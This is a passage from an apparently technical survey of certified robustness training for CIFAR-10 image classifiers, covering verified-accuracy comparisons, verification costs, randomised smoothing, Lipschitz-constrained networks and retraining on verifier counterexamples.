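|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67 | about 0 | 72.41 | 78.71 | about 0 | 35.93 |
| EDAC | 89.18 | about 0 | 72.42 | 78.95 | about 0 | 42.48 |
| IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 56.10 | 48.51 | 35.28 | 35.48 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 57.11 | 57.28 | 48.25 | 32.59 | 32.77 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 65.56 | 52.71 | 35.34 | 36.11 |
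| TAPS | 74.44 | 61.27 | 62.62 | 49.96 | 35.25 | 35.69 |
| STAPS | 77.05 | 64.21 | 66.09 | 51.49 | 35.11 | 35.54 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 67.69 | 54.28 | 35.41 | 36.02 |
| CC-Dist | 81.59 | 64.43 | 70.62 | 55.18 | 35.05 | 36.40 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 68.39 | 53.69 | 35.84 | 36.69 |

The "about 0" entries rest on only ten test images each.

The three studies used different verifiers. Mao and colleagues used MN-BaB with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, De Palma used OVAL with 600 seconds, and Melis and colleagues used α,β-CROWN with 1,000 seconds. These differences probably matter little for these networks. When Mao and colleagues compared MN-BaB with OVAL at 2/255, the two disagreed on only 15 of 10,000 images.

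Verification usually takes longer than training. At 2/255, Mao and colleagues needed about 10 hours to train the MTL-IBP network on one GPU and 75 hours to verify it. AD-CERT took about 7 hours to train, not counting the teacher, and 73 hours to verify. At 8/255, it took about 4 hours to train and 10 to verify. Kaulen and colleagues found that cutting the time limit per image from 1,000 seconds to 100 did not change their ranking of the best CIFAR-10 networks. For their MTL-IBP networks at 2/255, it reduced the total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208.

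At 2/255, combining attacks with bounds has improved on plain IBP by about 9 points of verified accuracy and 12 points of clean accuracy, but at 8/255, verified accuracy has barely improved. Kaulen and colleagues tuned IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP with the same automated search, allowing 300 training runs per method. One of their IBP networks reached 35.35% verified accuracy, half a point below AD-CERT, and 50.98% clean accuracy.

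The small differences near the top of the table are not reliable. At 2/255, Melis and colleagues trained CC-Dist with their own teacher and settings and obtained 59.80% verified accuracy, almost 5 points below De Palma's figure. They acknowledge that more tuning might close the gap.

All the scores may also be somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings using the test set. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings using separate validation images instead, at 2/255, every method gave worse combinations of clean and verified accuracy on the test set.

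### Comparison with adversarial training

Certified training greatly increases the share of images that a verifier can prove robust. De Palma ran a verifier on the first 500 test images for both the CC-Dist networks and their teachers. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, it proved 64.4% of the images robust for the CC-Dist network and 1.2% for the teacher. At 8/255, the figures were 35.8% and 0.0%.

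Training a network so that it can be verified does not make it more accurate under attack. At 2/255, AD-CERT's clean accuracy is 9.5 points below its teacher's, and its attacked accuracy is 4 points below. At 8/255, its clean accuracy is 19.9 points below the teacher's 73.55%, and its attacked accuracy is 5.3 points below the teacher's 41.99%. The best adversarially trained networks on RobustBench, which are far larger and use generated images, have about twice AD-CERT's attacked accuracy at 8/255.

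If attacks on adversarially trained networks give a close estimate of their true robust accuracy, those networks are better in practice on both standard and robust accuracy. The certified network is preferable when the user needs a guaranteed minimum robust accuracy.

Some images seem to be hard for every certified method. Mao and colleagues took six networks, each trained with a different method, and counted how many a verifier could prove robust at each test image. With a perturbation radius of 8/255, the verifier could prove none of the networks robust at 5,206 of the 10,000 images, and all six at 2,268. If the networks' failures had been independent, only about 766 images would have had no proof for any network. Switching training methods is therefore unlikely to fix most of the failures.

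### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee without analysing the network's ReLUs. It adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every value in an image, has the network classify many noisy copies, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced the standard version in 2019. If the network gives the same answer on a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is above one half, the smoothed answer stays the same under every change with an L2 size below

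R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal random number stays below with probability p. Nobody can test all possible noisy copies, so the user estimates p from a sample. The guarantee therefore holds only with high probability, and it applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network.

If σ is 0.25 and all 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, then p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and R is about 0.95. An L∞ budget of 2/255 allows L2 changes of up to 0.43, so the guarantee covers it. A budget of 8/255 allows L2 changes of up to 1.74, which is larger than R can be for any image at this sample size and noise level. More noise raises the limit but makes the images harder to classify.

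A recent adaptive version follows the same pattern. In the comparison by Mao and colleagues, its best verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 51.98% at 2/255 and 14.57% at 8/255, well below MTL-IBP in both cases. With σ set to 0.25, its verified accuracy at 8/255 was zero.

Smoothing is a better choice for L2 neighbourhoods, where interval bounds work badly. A box that contains an L2 ball of radius 1 around an image also contains every possible image, so bounds over the box prove nothing useful. Smoothing also works with a network of any size or design. Its main drawback is the computation each prediction needs. The example needs 100,000 runs of the network for one guarantee, while a network with certified training needs one run per prediction, plus the computation for any verification.

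### Lipschitz-constrained networks

A second approach builds the limit into the architecture. In a 1-Lipschitz network for L∞, no score can change by more than the L∞ size of the change to the image. The gap between two scores can therefore shrink by at most 2ε, so a margin above 2ε proves robustness. At ε = 8/255, the margin has to exceed 0.063. Checking this takes a single run of the network, and the guarantee is certain apart from rounding errors.

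An ordinary weighted sum doesn't have this property unless its absolute weights add up to at most 1. One alternative is a neuron that outputs the L∞ distance between its inputs and a stored list of numbers:

output = max over j of |xⱼ − wⱼ| + b.

If no input to such a layer changes by more than ε, neither does its output, and the same is true of any number of such layers in a row.

SortNet, which builds on such distance functions, has a clean accuracy of 54.84% and a verified accuracy of 40.39% at 8/255. Its verified accuracy is 4.55 points higher than AD-CERT's, and its clean accuracy is slightly higher. At 2/255, however, SortNet has a clean accuracy of 67.72% and a verified accuracy of 56.94%, both far below those of the best ReLU networks. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations at 8/255.

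These networks are harder to train. In the distance neuron, only the input with the largest difference affects the output, so most weights receive no gradient from a given image. Other designs limit how much a change in the input can grow, measured in L2, from layer to layer. De Palma considers Lipschitz methods and smoothing most effective for L2.

### Retraining on counterexamples

A more direct way to combine the two procedures would be to verify a network, add the verifier's counterexamples to the training images, and train again. Pei and colleagues retrained on failures that VeriVis found, which gives some evidence for this approach with small, enumerable sets of changes, though from only ten test images.

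For L∞ neighbourhoods, the benefit of training on a complete verifier's counterexamples remains unproven. None of the certified training methods in CTBENCH uses them, and neither do CC-Dist or AD-CERT. Time is one obstacle. Verifying AD-CERT on 10,000 test images at 2/255 took about three days, so one pass through the 50,000 training images would take about 15 days at the same rate. The counterexamples would also go out of date as the weights changed.

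SuperSimple's results on image classifiers suggest that the verifier's counterexamples might also add little to what an attack provides. When the verifier times out on an image, it supplies no counterexample to train on. Certified training instead uses the verifier's bounds, which give a gradient for every image, including those that no attack can break.
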